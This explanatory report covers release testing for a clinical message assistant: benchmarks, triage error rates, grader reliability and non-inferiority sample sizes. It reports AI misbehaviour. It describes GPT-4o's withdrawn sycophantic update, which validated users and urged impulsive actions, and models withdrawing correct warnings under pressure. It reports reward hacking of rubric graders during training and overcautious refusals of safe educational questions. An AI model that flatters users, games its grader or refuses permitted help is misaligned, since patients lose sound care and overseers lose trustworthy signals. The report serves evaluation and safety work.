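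### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a general assistant in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had passed most of OpenAI's checks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as sycophantic, validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of the model's memory of past conversations, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its account does not separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

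Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but its release process had no test for it. The company released the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

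The A/B test had the same weakness as a shared grader. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures, and training had just rewarded the model for favorable ratings. A model that had learned to please people would probably pass. The clinics could make the same mistake by tuning their assistant on the drafts clinicians pick, then releasing the new version because clinicians pick its drafts more often.

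Afterwards, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. Until then, the tests that could block a release had dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and would give more weight to hands-on testing. It planned to let volunteers try some models before release, and promised to publish known limitations even for small updates.

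The episode provides little direct evidence about medicine. OpenAI's account gives no medical scores from before or after the update and no count of people harmed. Infobae mentions a Reddit user who said that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine, but this is one unverified story. The episode is better evidence about release decisions, because a developer with extensive tests, expert reviewers and a live trial still approved a version that it soon had to withdraw.

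### What later releases report

The May 2026 card for GPT-5.5 Instant and the August card for GPT-5.6 have no section on sycophancy, so neither shows that OpenAI used it as a release criterion. OpenAI may still test for it internally or report it with other releases. Both cards cover emotional reliance, a related problem in which a user comes to depend on the assistant. The contents lists of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) include a separate test called MentalHealthBench.

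The August card also reports that in deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's policy, down from 96.7% for the previous version. The share of messages that broke the policy therefore tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI describes the decline as statistically significant but released the model, noting that undesirable responses had not increased in online experiments and saying that it would keep monitoring.

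That decision may have been reasonable. Sol scored 15.6 points higher than GPT-5.5 Instant on HealthBench Professional and made about 60% fewer factual errors on difficult prompts. Unlike the GPT-4o trial, the online experiments tested for harmful responses as well as popular ones. But serious conversations about self-harm are rare in ordinary use, so these experiments could easily miss an increase in bad answers. Without a limit fixed in advance, outsiders cannot tell whether a larger decline would have stopped the release.

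OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna on 29 October 2026 to make ChatGPT's answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that the updated model made more factual errors than the version from three weeks earlier on all six of OpenAI's measures, but fewer than the August model.

| GPT-6 Luna | 7 October | 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
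| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

Shorter answers do not explain the lower HealthBench scores, because OpenAI's length adjustment favors brevity. The drop on MentalHealthBench is about three times the new score's standard error of 0.97, so it is probably not due to chance. OpenAI disclosed these declines, as it had promised after the GPT-4o update. However, it did not publish a comparison showing how much less flattering the new version was, according to the technology site Mixed, which Infobae cites. A clinic deciding whether to switch could therefore see how much the health scores fell, but not whether the assistant had become any better at maintaining a correct warning.

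## What should the gate measure?

A gate should count the specific failures that could hurt a patient, and several of those counts should each be able to stop a release. An overall score is too lenient because good points elsewhere can offset a missed emergency. Draft A, the warm and thorough reply that never mentions a blood clot, gets anywhere from 0% to 67% depending on how the clinics score it.

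### Points that add up

HealthBench is the most widely reported of the current instruments. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* describes how 262 doctors from 60 countries helped OpenAI create its conversations, which cover 26 specialties and 49 languages. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI chose 525 cases from 15,079 conversations with clinicians. Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026), in *MDIA*, give the scoring formula for each case:

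score = points earned / total positive points available

Some criteria carry negative points, so a harmful statement can lower the score. The final result is the average over all cases.

Suppose the clinics write a rubric of this kind for the message about the swollen calf. It gives 10 points for telling the patient to come in today because of a possible clot, 6 for a safe dose of ibuprofen, 5 for side effects, 5 for clear and kind language, and 4 for advice to raise the leg. Draft A earns every point except the 10 for the warning, which gives it 20 out of 30, or 67%. Draft B earns 10 for the warning and perhaps 5 for clarity, or 50%. The clinics could give the warning more points, but Draft A would still get credit for a reply that might leave a clot untreated.

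*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) avoids this problem by giving a score of zero to any answer that contains a safety-critical error. If the clinics counted the missing warning as such an error, Draft A's score would fall from 67% to 0%.

Averaging over cases also hides how much a model varies. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), worst-case scores on HealthBench were about a third lower than average scores. Those were 2025 models, but the clinics should still generate several replies to each test message, since a patient receives only one.

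In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed HealthBench Professional scores of 63.4 for Astra (before the later correction), 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI ran the Claude tests itself. Physicians' own written answers scored 43.7 in the original paper. The models' higher scores do not mean they are better doctors, because answers that cover many points score well on a rubric, and a busy physician may write only the point that matters.

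### Severe errors and omissions

NOHARM measures harm more directly. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) started from 100 real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case they listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, 4,249 in total, and three physicians rated every action from 1 to 9. A model makes an error of omission if it leaves out an appropriate action (rated 7 to 9) and an error of commission if it recommends an inappropriate one (rated 1 to 3). Errors are severe for actions rated 1 or 9, moderate for 2 or 8, and mild for 3 or 7, but an error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

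The scoring weights mild, moderate and severe errors at 1, 8 and 24. The table applies this scoring to the two drafts, using invented ratings.

| Appropriate action | Rating | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her to be seen today | 9 | 24 | No | Yes |
| Say the swelling could be a blood clot | 8 | 8 | No | Yes |
| Say to call an ambulance for chest pain or breathlessness | 8 | 8 | No | No |
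| Give a safe dose of ibuprofen | 7 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Mention stomach upset | 7 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Suggest raising the leg | 7 | 1 | Yes | No |

Two formulas separate the kinds of error:

precision = weight of appropriate actions recommended / weight of all rated actions recommended

recall = weight of appropriate actions recommended / weight of all appropriate actions

NOHARM combines precision and recall into an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Draft A has perfect precision, because everything in it is sound advice. Its recall is 3/43, or 7%, and its F1 is 0.13. Draft B has a recall of 32/43, or 74%, and an F1 of 0.85. If every action had the same weight, Draft A would have the higher recall, 50% compared with 33%.

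The gate should count omissions separately because they are the more common danger. Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical tools that look up medical sources. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. The four clinical tools had the lowest error rates. An imaginary adviser that recommends nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the models.

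The omission figure is probably somewhat too high. The grader was strict and often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might add without being told. But Draft A's fault is an omission of this kind, and when an assistant talks directly to patients, no doctor is there to add the missing advice.

The weights also need care. The researchers chose 1, 8 and 24 because they gave stable rankings of the models, not because a severe error is 24 times as bad as a mild one. In a weighted total, a new version could make up for one extra missed clot by fixing 24 trivial slips. The clinics should therefore set their limit on the plain number of severe errors:

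severe-error rate = replies with at least one severe error / all replies tested

NOHARM's cases are questions from doctors, so it is less informative about assistants for patients. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) cites a test by Draelos and colleagues on 222 questions from patients, in which 5% to 13% of answers were unsafe. The models tested included GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, which are now old.

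### Triage, referral and refusal

Triage errors can go in either direction, and each needs its own rate:

under-triage = urgent cases given non-urgent advice / all urgent cases

over-triage = non-urgent cases given urgent advice / all non-urgent cases

Draft A is a case of under-triage. Reporting under-triage and over-triage separately would also expose the problem in the earlier example of 1,000 test messages, where tuning raised overall accuracy but also raised under-triage from 5% to 55%. If all the mistakes on the 980 non-urgent messages were false alarms, over-triage fell from 10% to 7%. Tuning could easily cause a shift like this if raters dislike alarming replies.

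An assistant that sends everyone to hospital would pass a gate that limits only under-triage, because it never misses an emergency. Over-triage can also harm patients. In NOHARM's example of a simple urinary infection, sending the patient to the emergency room counts as inappropriate.

Refusals need the same two measurements: how often the assistant fails to refer someone who needs care, and how often it withholds help it could safely give. Cruz and Rey-Blanco ran into the second problem while building a medical system for their company, TietAI. They added a check for dangerous combinations of drug and patient. When they applied it to every kind of task, the system began refusing educational questions that just mentioned a drug, and its score fell by 13.8 points on a sample of 50 cases. They then limited the check to tasks such as translating prescriptions and writing discharge instructions.

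Which model withholds too much can depend on the topic. *IatroBench* (2026), a preregistered benchmark, scores the harm from omissions in clinical answers on a scale from 0 to 4. In one harm-reduction scenario, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2, while Claude Opus scored 0. In one of the "golden hour" scenarios, GPT-5.2 scored 0 and Opus scored 1.2. The clinics' test set should therefore include requests where caution is tempting but unhelpful, such as a question about the safest way to take a medicine the patient has already decided to take.

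### Confidence and dangerous errors

An assistant is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If the assistant claims to be 90% sure on 100 messages and is right on 80 of them, that group's gap is 10 points. Tuning could widen the gap if raters reward a confident tone. But the measure does not apply to Draft A, which never suggests a cause for the swelling and so has no confidence to check.

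Calibration also treats all errors alike. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, try to single out the dangerous ones. Their framework, SaFE-Scale, uses 200 multiple-choice radiology questions on which a radiologist labelled the wrong options. A high-risk error is a wrong choice that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or mismanagement. It counts as dangerous overconfidence if the model's confidence is at least 0.80. Confidence here means how often the model picks the same option when asked repeatedly, not the confidence it states to the user.

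The researchers tested 34 models in six set-ups. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

| Set-up | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence | High-risk share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% | 45% |
| Clean evidence written by a clinician | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% | 44% |
| Clean evidence plus one distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% | 47% |
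| One-step search of a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% | 40% |
| Multi-step search and reasoning | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 47% |
| As much retrieved text as fits | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% | 41% |

Clean evidence helped far more than anything else, but the clinicians wrote it knowing the right answer, so no real product could supply it. Searching helped a little. Multi-step search was more accurate than one-step search, so a gate that measured only accuracy would have chosen it, even though it produced more high-risk errors and more dangerous overconfidence.

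The title's claim that safety and accuracy diverge is stronger than most of these figures support. In every set-up, 40% to 47% of wrong answers were high-risk, so dangerous errors mostly rose and fell with total errors. The two kinds of search are the clearest exception. The reason to count high-risk errors separately is that accuracy cannot reveal such exceptions.

The models' confidence was a poor warning sign. When they were given only the question, it averaged 94.9% on correct answers and 87.8% on high-risk errors. A clinic that checked only the answers the model seemed unsure about would miss many dangerous ones. The errors were also concentrated, with more than half of the models making a high-risk error on each of 15 questions. The clinics should read the failures on their hardest messages one by one, because a few recurring cases may account for much of the danger.

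In SaFE-Scale, the set-up explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors and the model family only 8%. This suggests that a gate should test the assistant with the same search tools and patient records it will have in the clinic. SaFE-Scale did not compare models before and after tuning, so it cannot show how tuning affects the rate of high-risk errors.

### Withdrawn warnings and uneven results

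A single reply cannot show whether the assistant would stand by good advice. For that, the clinics need the test conversations described earlier and the rate

withdrawal = correct answers dropped under pressure / answers correct at the start

An assistant that never mentions clots would score perfectly on this measure, because it has no correct warnings to withdraw. A useful second measure is the share of emergency conversations that end with the right advice. An assistant that warns 90% of patients in these conversations and withdraws 2% of those warnings would score about 88%, compared with 50% for one that warns half the patients and withdraws no warnings.

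All of these rates can differ between specialties, languages and groups of patients, so the clinics should look at the worst group as well as the average. The worst group is hard to identify when each group has few cases. On HealthBench Professional, an early version of the TietAI system scored 74.3 on kidney cases, its best specialty, and 24.3 on eye cases, its worst. The benchmark has 525 cases across 26 specialties, or about 20 for each. Cruz and Rey-Blanco put the uncertainty of a full-benchmark score at about 2.3 points, which implies about 12 points for a specialty with 20 cases. Much of the 50-point gap could therefore be chance.

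A more efficient test changes one detail of a case and keeps the rest the same. NOHARM includes ten variants of each case, with changes that specialists agreed should not affect the advice, such as adding an unrelated past illness. Every model did worse on the variants. The clinics could vary the swollen calf message in the same way, sending it in English and Spanish, from a woman of 35 and a man of 80, and in fluent and halting prose. The assistant should tell every patient to come in today.

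### How far can graders be trusted?

All of these measures require someone to judge whether an answer is harmful or incomplete, and physicians often disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 physician judgements of whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two people guessing at that rate would disagree on about 35% of cases. Corrected for chance, agreement is only about 0.36, where 1 is perfect.

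Differences in how strictly physicians graded explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and the criterion explained 15.8%. Most of the rest was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. The clinics can therefore improve agreement somewhat by giving graders the whole record, including the date of the knee operation.

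NOHARM's physicians agreed much more closely. Their ratings of appropriate and inappropriate actions fell within a three-point range on a nine-point scale 95.5% of the time. But that range is fairly wide, and they were judging single actions, such as ordering a scan, which is easier than judging a whole answer.

Model graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with one another. NOHARM's grader reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.80, against 0.78 between physicians. For HealthBench, both kinds of agreement ranged from 55% to 75%. In MedHELM, a collection of tests covering work such as writing notes and communicating with patients, a jury of language models had a reliability of 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians (cited by Borgohain and Mariathas). Both figures are low on a scale where 1 would mean that scores differ only because the answers differ.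 Matching physicians is a modest achievement when they disagree so much.

A grader can also agree well with clinicians on average and still miss harm. The model grader in *Fully Open Meditron* matched clinicians' choices fairly well but was barely sensitive to harm. A better check is to plant errors and see whether the grader finds them. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 200 pairs of radiology reports that differed by a clinically significant error and 200 pairs that differed only in harmless ways. In a single pass, six of the eight models caught at least 94% of the significant errors, but the rate at which all eight tolerated harmless differences ranged from 8% to 84%. GPT-5.1 caught 98.5% of the errors and tolerated 42.5% of the harmless differences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 91.5% of the errors and tolerated 84.0% of the harmless differences.

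Preference tuning often changes how a model writes, so a grader that treats new wording as an error could report a decline when only the style changed. The clinics could make their own version of this test by removing the warning from some good replies and rephrasing others.

Length can mislead a grader in the other direction, because longer answers meet more criteria. Length-adjusted scores subtract a penalty for each extra character:

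adjusted score = score − c × (length − reference length)

*KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives values of c that amount to a penalty of 2.9 points per 1,000 characters on HealthBench Professional and 7.8 on HealthBench Hard. KMed-31B, a medical model, wrote about 4,100 characters per answer on HealthBench Hard, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrote 1,700. KMed-31B ranked above GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 before the length adjustment but below both afterwards, when it scored 25.3, GPT-5.6 Sol 41.2 and Claude Opus 5 32.0. On NOHARM, by contrast, a penalty for long answers left the ranking almost unchanged. A length penalty would not make up for a test's failure to detect Draft A's fault, though. If Draft A is 1,000 characters longer than Draft B, it loses about 3 points on the HealthBench Professional scale, but the gap between them in the points example was 17.

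Smaller choices about how the test is run also affect the score. The TietAI system scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. In an earlier version, giving the system the whole conversation instead of only the last message raised the score from 61.0 to 66.0. Both differences are larger than the 2.9-point gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's launch page. The clinics have to settle on one grader and one test procedure before they compare two versions.

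A grader's errors matter even more when a model is trained against its rubric scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and had three stronger models recheck the points it gained. With GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, all three rejected 39% of the newly earned points early in training and 65% by the end. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

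The most common fault was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the reply met only one part. If the clinics' rubric requires a reply to mention a clot and tell the patient to come in today, a careless grader might accept a reply that only mentions the clot. Making each part a separate criterion would make that mistake less likely.

A better grader cannot make up for gaps in the rubric. Even with the stronger grader, judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges who didn't use it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, less concise and less relevant. The judges were all language models, so the result needs to be confirmed with physicians. It is still a good reason for a gate to include some replies that physicians grade without a rubric, looking for any serious problem.

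### When does a better grade mean better care?

Croxford and colleagues list the properties a grading scheme needs. Different graders should give similar scores. The criteria should cover what matters, and the score should reflect quality, not other features such as length. The score should also agree with an outside standard, a property called criterion validity. For a clinical gate, the most demanding outside standard is patient outcomes.

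A measure can be sensible and still fail that last test. Cardiologists learned this from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, in which drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack increased deaths. For the clinics' assistant, the harm from a missed emergency depends on a chain of events:

harm = P(emergency) × P(draft misses it) × P(clinician sends it unchanged) × P(patient gets no other care) × P(delay causes harm)

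Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Graders see only the second probability. Suppose a new version cuts the share of emergencies that drafts miss from 10% to 5%. If clinicians then trust the drafts more and send twice the share of faulty ones unchanged, patients are no safer.

A measure is a valid stand-in for an outcome if changes in one reliably predict changes in the other. Showing this takes many comparisons between versions, each with both a graded result and a patient outcome:

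change in outcome = a + b × change in measure + error

The slope b should be clearly different from zero, and the errors should be small enough for the prediction to be useful. Each comparison gives only one point on the graph, so estimating the slope requires several. The relationship must also hold after training, since a model tuned to a measure may improve its score in ways that no longer help patients.

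The checks on HealthBench, NOHARM and SaFE-Scale described above compare grades with clinicians' judgements. None links a score to patients' outcomes, so they do not show that any of these scores is a valid substitute for those outcomes. Wu and colleagues say that NOHARM's harm rates are not rates of real clinical events, and Cruz and Rey-Blanco call such benchmarks technical proxies.

Some measures are more closely tied to patient outcomes than others. Under-triage can lead to harm directly and in well-understood ways. For example, an untreated clot can travel to the lungs. A total rubric score is not tied to harm in this way, because the same total can result from omitting a warning or from omitting a remark about stomach upset. A failure on under-triage is therefore a good reason to stop a release, though a pass does not prove that patients will do better.

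### A core set

For the message assistant, five results should each be able to block a release, however good the others are.

| Measure | Can it block release alone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Severe-error rate, with omissions and wrong advice counted separately | Yes | Catches harmful replies that score well overall |
| Under-triage | Yes | Emergencies are too rare to affect an average |
| Over-triage and unsuitable refusal | Yes, with a looser limit | Prevents a version from passing by sending everyone to hospital |
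| Withdrawal of correct emergency warnings | Yes | Single replies cannot reveal it |
| Severe errors and under-triage in the worst-served language or patient group | Yes | A good average can hide a group at risk |
| Calibration and dangerous overconfidence | Only if users see or rely on the assistant's confidence | Many replies state no confidence |
| Total rubric score, length and rater preference | No | Useful for finding problems, but good points can offset dangerous ones |

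Draft A would count against a version on the first two rows. Physicians should confirm any severe error that a model grader reports before that error blocks a release. They should also check a sample of the replies the grader passed, because any omission the grader missed won't be in its report.

The list is short partly because every blocking measure makes the gate more likely to reject a sound version. If each of the five measures had a 5% chance of rejecting a sound version, and their errors were independent, the gate would reject one about 23% of the time.

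## How can versions before and after tuning be compared offline?

Clinics can compare the two versions offline, with no replies reaching patients, by having both answer the same unseen messages and counting the replies that contain a serious error. The tuned version passes only if the results rule out an increase in serious errors larger than a margin fixed beforehand. With realistic error rates, this takes thousands of messages, and the number grows quickly when graders are unreliable or dangerous cases are rare.

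### Setting up the comparison

The clinics first freeze everything that can affect a reply: both checkpoints, their instructions and settings, and the search tools and patient records they use. If the assistant searches medical websites, they save the results and give both versions the same copy. They then draw messages at random from recent weeks, leaving out any patient whose messages went into the tuning data. They keep vague messages because the assistant will have to answer those too.

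Both versions answer every message. A hard message tends to trip both of them, so comparing the replies message by message cancels much of the luck in which messages the clinics happened to draw. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired difference, which measures how far chance is likely to move the result:

SE_difference = √( SE_old² + SE_new² − 2 · SE_old · SE_new · correlation )

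The correlation is between the two versions' scores on the same messages. The higher it is, the more precise the comparison.

Miller also recommends sampling several replies per question and averaging their scores to reduce random variation. In his example, two replies per question cut the variance of a score by a third, and four cut it by half. More replies could cut it by at most two-thirds there, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. He advises against lowering the temperature (the setting that controls randomness) to get steadier replies, since that changes the behavior under test.

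Graders should see each reply on its own, in random order, without knowing which version wrote it. Preference tuning makes the version harder to hide because it often gives a model a recognizable style. Clinics can strip out formatting and ask graders afterwards to guess which version wrote each reply. If they guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

Before settling on the measures, the clinics could also look for changes nobody expected. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a method in which a language model reads about 20 pairs of outputs from two versions and proposes a difference between them. A blinded test on new outputs then confirms or rejects that difference. If the method showed that the tuned version tends to move warnings to the last paragraph, the clinics could add a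 measure for that.

The last step before grading is to register the measures, margins, number of messages and method of analysis, along with what happens if the tuned version fails. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) sets out a strict version of this, in which the developer picks one candidate using development data and tests it once on separate cases. If the candidate fails, the old version stays in use. A developer who adjusts the model after that needs new cases for the next attempt.

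### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Suppose the clinics test only 300 messages. The tuned version alone makes a serious error on 9 of them, and the old version alone on 3. The difference is 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to 4.3. The interval includes zero, so the difference is not statistically significant. This does not show that tuning was harmless, because the data are also compatible with about four extra serious errors per hundred replies.

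A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. With b messages on which only the tuned version errs, c on which only the old one does, and n messages in all, the tuned version passes if

(b − c)/n + 1.96 · SE < margin, with SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

The left side is the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. With a margin of 1 point, the 300-message test fails, since 4.3 is well above 1.

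A small or noisy test widens the interval, which makes both harm and non-inferiority harder to show. Poor data therefore makes release more likely under a rule that blocks only detected harm and less likely under a non-inferiority rule. Zhang and colleagues calculate an example in which a new version is 20 points worse, the tolerance is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. The first rule releases this version 56% of the time, and the non-inferiority rule releases it less than 0.1% of the time.

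One simulation tested an update on 32 groups of users, with 512 cases in each, and made it slightly too harmful for one group. The "no detected harm" rule released the update in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for the non-inferiority rule. The 99.7% rate was partly due to the rule's correction for making 32 comparisons, which made harm in any one group harder to detect. The harm was also just over the limit (a loss of 2.2 points against a tolerance of 2), so larger losses would be easier to detect. The simulation used artificial scores, and in a small test with real image classifiers, every proposed update failed for lack of data.

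### How many messages?

In this example with invented numbers, both versions make a serious error in 5% of replies, and on 4% of messages only one version makes such an error.

| | Tuned version safe | Tuned version errs |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version safe** | 93% | 2% |
| **Old version errs** | 2% | 3% |

The margin is 1 percentage point. The clinics accept a 2.5% chance of passing a version that is worse by exactly the margin (a one-sided α of 0.025), and want a 90% chance of passing one that is just as safe as the old version (a power of 90%). The matching values from the normal distribution are 1.96 and 1.28, so

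n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × 0.04 / 0.01² ≈ 4,200 messages

If each version answered different messages, the 0.04 would become 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and each version would need about 10,000 messages. Pairing therefore cuts the number of replies to grade from 20,000 to 8,400. At three minutes per reply, physicians would need 420 hours to grade them, less time than ClinAlign's physicians spent on its rubrics.

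With 4,200 messages, the tuned version can make about 16 more serious errors than the old one and still pass. For example, if only the tuned version makes a serious error on 92 messages and only the old version does on 84, the difference is 0.19 percentage points and its upper confidence limit is 0.81, so the tuned version passes. The comparison needs fewer messages if tuning actually lowers the rate of serious errors. About 1,900 would be enough if the rate fell by half a percentage point.

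The disagreement rate is the hardest input to guess, and doubling it doubles the required sample, so it is worth estimating in a small pilot. Some disagreement is random variation between replies, which repeated sampling reduces. If three-quarters of the variance in this example were random, sampling three replies per message from each version would halve the number of messages to 2,100 but raise the number of replies to grade from 8,400 to 12,600. Repeated sampling therefore helps most when suitable messages are scarce and grading is cheap.

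The formula also assumes that the messages are independent. Ten rewordings of the swollen calf message are closer to one case than to ten. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent, so the same precision would take about nine times as many questions. Such mistakes seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. If the clinics' calculated standard error were half the true one, a version exactly at the margin would pass about 16% of the time instead of 2.5%. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, handles both clustered questions and sample size calculations.

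Some tasks need far less grading. If both versions give a message the same urgency label, they are both right or both wrong, so the message cannot affect the difference in their accuracy. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) builds a test on this fact. When the two models disagreed often enough to need any labels, the test used a median of 327 labels, against 2,906 for labelling cases at random. If the clinics' versions disagreed about the urgency of 200 out of 4,200 messages, a physician would have to judge only those 200 to compare them. The messages they agree on still matter for the absolute limit, since both versions may be missing the same emergency. The method does not cover open-ended answers that someone has to judge, so its guarantees would not apply to the clinics' drafts.

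### Justifying the margin

A margin of 1 percentage point would let the rate of serious errors rise by a fifth, from 5% to 6%. In clinics that handle 50,000 messages a year, that allows up to 500 more drafts with a serious error each year. If clinicians catch nine in ten of those, 50 reach patients. The clinics have to decide whether they could defend that number to the patients concerned, and consider what they would gain in return.

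Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) covers non-inferior safety as well as efficacy. Under the draft, the sponsor must set a clinically justified safety margin, such as an acceptable increase in risk, before the trial. The guideline it would replace warns that no rule can cover all clinical situations. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* (2016) covers the effectiveness of drugs and biologics. None of the three documents concerns language models, but the same reasoning applies to them.

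Under the European draft, a sponsor may not widen the margin just because it expects the new treatment to be better in some other way. By the same reasoning, the clinics should not accept more missed clots just because they expect patients to like the tuned version's tone. They can test the tone separately and weigh any benefit once the safety results are in.

The agency's draft also rejects choosing a margin because an affordable trial could meet it. The clinics would make this mistake if they called 1 point acceptable because their budget allows 4,200 messages. The example at the start allowed only one extra serious error per thousand drafts, and testing a margin that strict would take 420,000 messages at the same disagreement rate. If the clinics believe that one per thousand is the right limit, they should say that their test cannot show that the new version meets it, and either keep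 the old version or restrict what the new one may answer.

### Rare emergencies

Some errors are so grave that the clinics would hope to see none at all, such as telling a patient with crushing chest pain to rest. Suppose the tuned version makes no such error in 3,000 messages. The highest true rate p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)^3000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

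At a rate of 0.1%, a clinic that sends 100,000 replies a year would send 100 with catastrophic errors. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take 30,000 messages without such an error. Zhang and colleagues found no harmful releases in 4,000 simulated trials, but still reported an upper limit of 0.092% for the true rate, using a slightly stricter confidence level.

Under-triage has a similar problem, because a random sample contains few emergencies. If 2% of messages describe one, 4,200 messages contain about 84. If the two versions disagree on 4% of those, the margin of error is more than 4 points either way. A test with a 2-point margin would need about 1,050 emergencies, and finding that many by random sampling would take over 50,000 messages.

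The clinics can add more emergencies to the test set from older records. They would look for patients whom a hospital diagnosed with a clot, a heart attack or sepsis within a week of sending a message, then add those messages. This would find messages like the one about the swollen calf, whereas a search for phrases such as "chest pain" would mostly find obvious emergencies. The clinics would report under-triage for these cases separately.

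An enriched set cannot give the overall error rate directly, because it contains too many emergencies. The standard correction weights each message by the inverse of its chance of selection:

difference = (1/N) Σ d_i / p_i

N is the number of messages in the pool, and the sum runs over the selected ones. For message i, p_i is the chance of selection, and d_i is 1 if only the tuned version makes an error, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. If the clinics select every known emergency but only one in 20 routine messages, each selected routine message counts 20 times. Every message in the pool needs some chance of selection, or the estimate will leave out some kinds of patients. Large weights add noise, so the enriched set is good for measuring under-triage but inefficient for measuring the overall error rate.

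### When graders miss errors

The calculations so far assume perfect graders. Suppose instead that a grader catches 70% of serious errors (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of safe replies (its specificity). Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use the standard relation

flagged rate = false-alarm rate + (sensitivity − false-alarm rate) × true rate

With a 70% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, the measured difference between versions is 0.65 times the true difference (0.70 − 0.05). If tuning raises the serious-error rate from 5% to 6.5%, the flagged rate rises from 8.25% to about 9.23%. This increase of about 0.98 points is just inside the 1-point margin, so given enough messages, the tuned version would pass even though its true increase of 1.5 points exceeds the limit by half.

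The European Medicines Agency warns about the same effect in drug trials. When a trial cannot detect differences well, the treatments look more alike than they are. This makes it harder to show that a drug works in an ordinary trial, but it can make a worse drug look acceptable in a non-inferiority trial.

The clinics can correct for this by shrinking the margin to 0.65 points as well, but they would then need about 32,000 messages instead of 4,200. The increase comes partly from the smaller margin and partly from the false alarms, which make the versions appear to disagree on about 13% of messages instead of 4% if the grader's mistakes on the two replies are independent.

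Physicians can instead check every reply that a model grader flags, which means reading about 1,400 replies rather than grading 8,400. Assuming the physicians are right, this removes the false alarms and leaves only the missed errors. The margin becomes 0.7 points, and the test needs about 8,700 messages.

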